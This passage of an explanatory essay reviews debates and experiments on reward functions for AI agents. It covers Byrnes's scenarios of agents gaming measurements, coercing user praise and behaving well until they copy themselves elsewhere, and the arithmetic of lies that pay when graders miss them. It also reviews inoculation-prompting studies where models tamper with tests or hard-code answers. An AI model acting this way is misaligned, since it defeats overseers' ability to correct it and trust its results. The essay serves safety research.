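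A single measurement wouldn't let users choose what their agent does, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines measurements according to each user's goal. It might use exam results for "help me learn Spanish" and heart rate, sleep and steps for "improve my fitness". Suppose the fitness reward initially counts sleep and steps equally. The agent gets the user to walk 20,000 steps a day, and the user reports being exhausted. The network then gives more weight to sleep. Silver and Sutton describe user feedback as the top-level goal and the measurements as the lower-level goal.

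Silver and Sutton argue that this could make AI safer, because people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would detect people's concern long before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent could raise the user's step count by strapping their tracker to a paint shaker, and their Spanish exam results by bribing or threatening the examiner. Feedback from the user doesn't solve this, since the agent can force the user to praise it. Byrnes imagines the network choosing among reward functions by setting 100 adjustable weights. If every setting leads a capable agent to do something terrible, a clever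 way of choosing between them doesn't help.

Byrnes accepts that trial and error works well today. When the boat in the racing game went round in circles, its designers could switch it off and change the points. Byrnes thinks this stops working once an agent plans well enough to expect the correction and prepare for it, perhaps by behaving well until it has copied itself elsewhere. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example assumes that the agent shows its mistakes while people can still fix them. They give no reason to expect this of an agent that gains by hiding its mistakes, so Byrnes has the stronger argument about very capable agents. Byrnes's claim that every setting is dangerous is less well supported, because it rests on examples and on the assumption that the trained agent would pursue whatever its reward function rewards. The coin experiment shows that this assumption may not hold.

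Neither side reports an experiment. Silver said on a podcast that making such systems safe would still take an enormous amount of research. Some of that research may happen soon, since the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver has left DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence, with about a billion dollars in initial funding.

### What kind of reward function would work?

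In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes proposes that researchers study reward functions as seriously as they study ways of maximising them. Byrnes says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably has only a few paragraphs on how to choose the reward.

One difficulty is that a grader can penalize only the lies it catches. Suppose a lie earns an agent 3 points, the grader catches one lie in five, and the penalty is 10 points. Lying then earns 3 − 0.2 × 10 = +1 point on average, so training encourages it. Doubling the penalty lowers the average to −1, which discourages lying. But an agent that can tell which lies the grader will catch can avoid those and still earn 3 points from each of the others, however large the penalty.

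*Reward Function Design*, a companion essay, calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Byrnes thinks people's social instincts work differently, because the brain's reward system responds to what a person is thinking. People can feel proud when they imagine a friend's approval, even if the friend never finds out what they did. An AI's reward could similarly depend on a reading of its internal activity, so that planning a lie would lower its reward even if nobody caught the lie. The obvious risk is that training would favour plans that the reading fails to detect.

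Byrnes also describes a dilemma about how long to keep adjusting an agent's desires to fit its reward. An agent whose desires fit the reward too closely will exploit the reward's errors. If its designers stop early, its desires will depend on accidents of its training, and it may apply them strangely in new situations. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule addresses a simpler version of this problem, in which the designer can estimate how far the proxy is from the true reward. Byrnes offers no solution and says nobody yet knows how the human reward system produces compassion. People's kindness suggests that some reward function can produce it, but people also grow up among others of roughly equal power, which may be part of why they are kind.

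### Changing what a reward teaches

An easier option for developers of language models is to leave a faulty reward in place and change what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, developers train the model with an instruction that permits or even requests the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction before release. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

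A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model's log-odds of cheating are the sum of a general tendency and an extra amount that applies only when the instruction is present. Training raises the log-odds from −4, where the model cheats about 2% of the time, to +4, where it cheats about 98% of the time. Without an instruction, the general tendency has to rise by the full 8. Now suppose an instruction that permits cheating already brings the log-odds to +3, because the model follows instructions. Training then has to add only 1. If half of that goes to the general tendency, the log-odds are −3.5 once the instruction is removed, and the model cheats about 3% of the time. If the instruction had no effect at first, training would have to add 8, and the same split would leave the log-odds at 0 without the instruction, so the model would cheat half the time. This fits an earlier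 finding, which Africa and Holmes cite, that meaningless prompts inoculate poorly.

Some experiments come close to this ideal. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models could pass an arithmetic task by tampering with the test. They cheated almost every time during training, when their prompt pointed out the loophole, but almost never after the researchers removed that part of the prompt. In a different coding environment, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that this technique, called inoculation, reduced cheating "only partially and inconsistently".

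Even when the method works, the cheating may come back if a user types something like the training instruction. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on programming answers that hard-coded the expected test results. This table shows how often it hard-coded its answers to new problems:

| Training | Prompts that don't ask for it | Training instruction or a close variant |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 96% | 96% |
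| Inoculation with an English instruction | 5% | 76% |
| Inoculation with a secret token | 4% | 30% |

The inoculated models also trained on some clean examples. The original model hard-coded 32% of its answers when prompted to, so inoculation with English made the model much more likely to cheat on request.

Prompts that don't directly ask for misbehaviour may also trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". These models did better on standard tests than models trained without the instruction, but they still misbehaved under several other prompts that had no such effect on GPT-4.1 before this training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which applied the same idea at an earlier stage of training, found that even a prompt negating the original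 instruction often brought the misbehaviour back.

Africa and Holmes tried to fix this with the secret token in the table. They teach the model a new word that stands for the bad behaviour, use it as the training instruction, and delete it before release so that no user can type it. The method worked well for reckless advice about sports and finance but failed for flattery and harassment. Attackers who had access to the model's internals and searched for effective prompts could still bring back much of the reckless advice in one of three models and some of it in another. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour rather than removing it.

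*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same protection by changing what a Llama model believed about cheating, but this didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour that comes with learning to cheat. The model was trained first on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on coding problems with faulty tests. A related method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels how strong the grading is during training, so that developers can later ask for the behaviour that goes with stronger grading. It has had only two small trials so far.

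These experiments show that the same faulty reward can produce quite different models depending on the instruction given with it. They also suggest why Turner's recipe for a reward optimiser removes the instruction before training. A model trained with the instruction might pursue reward only when told to.
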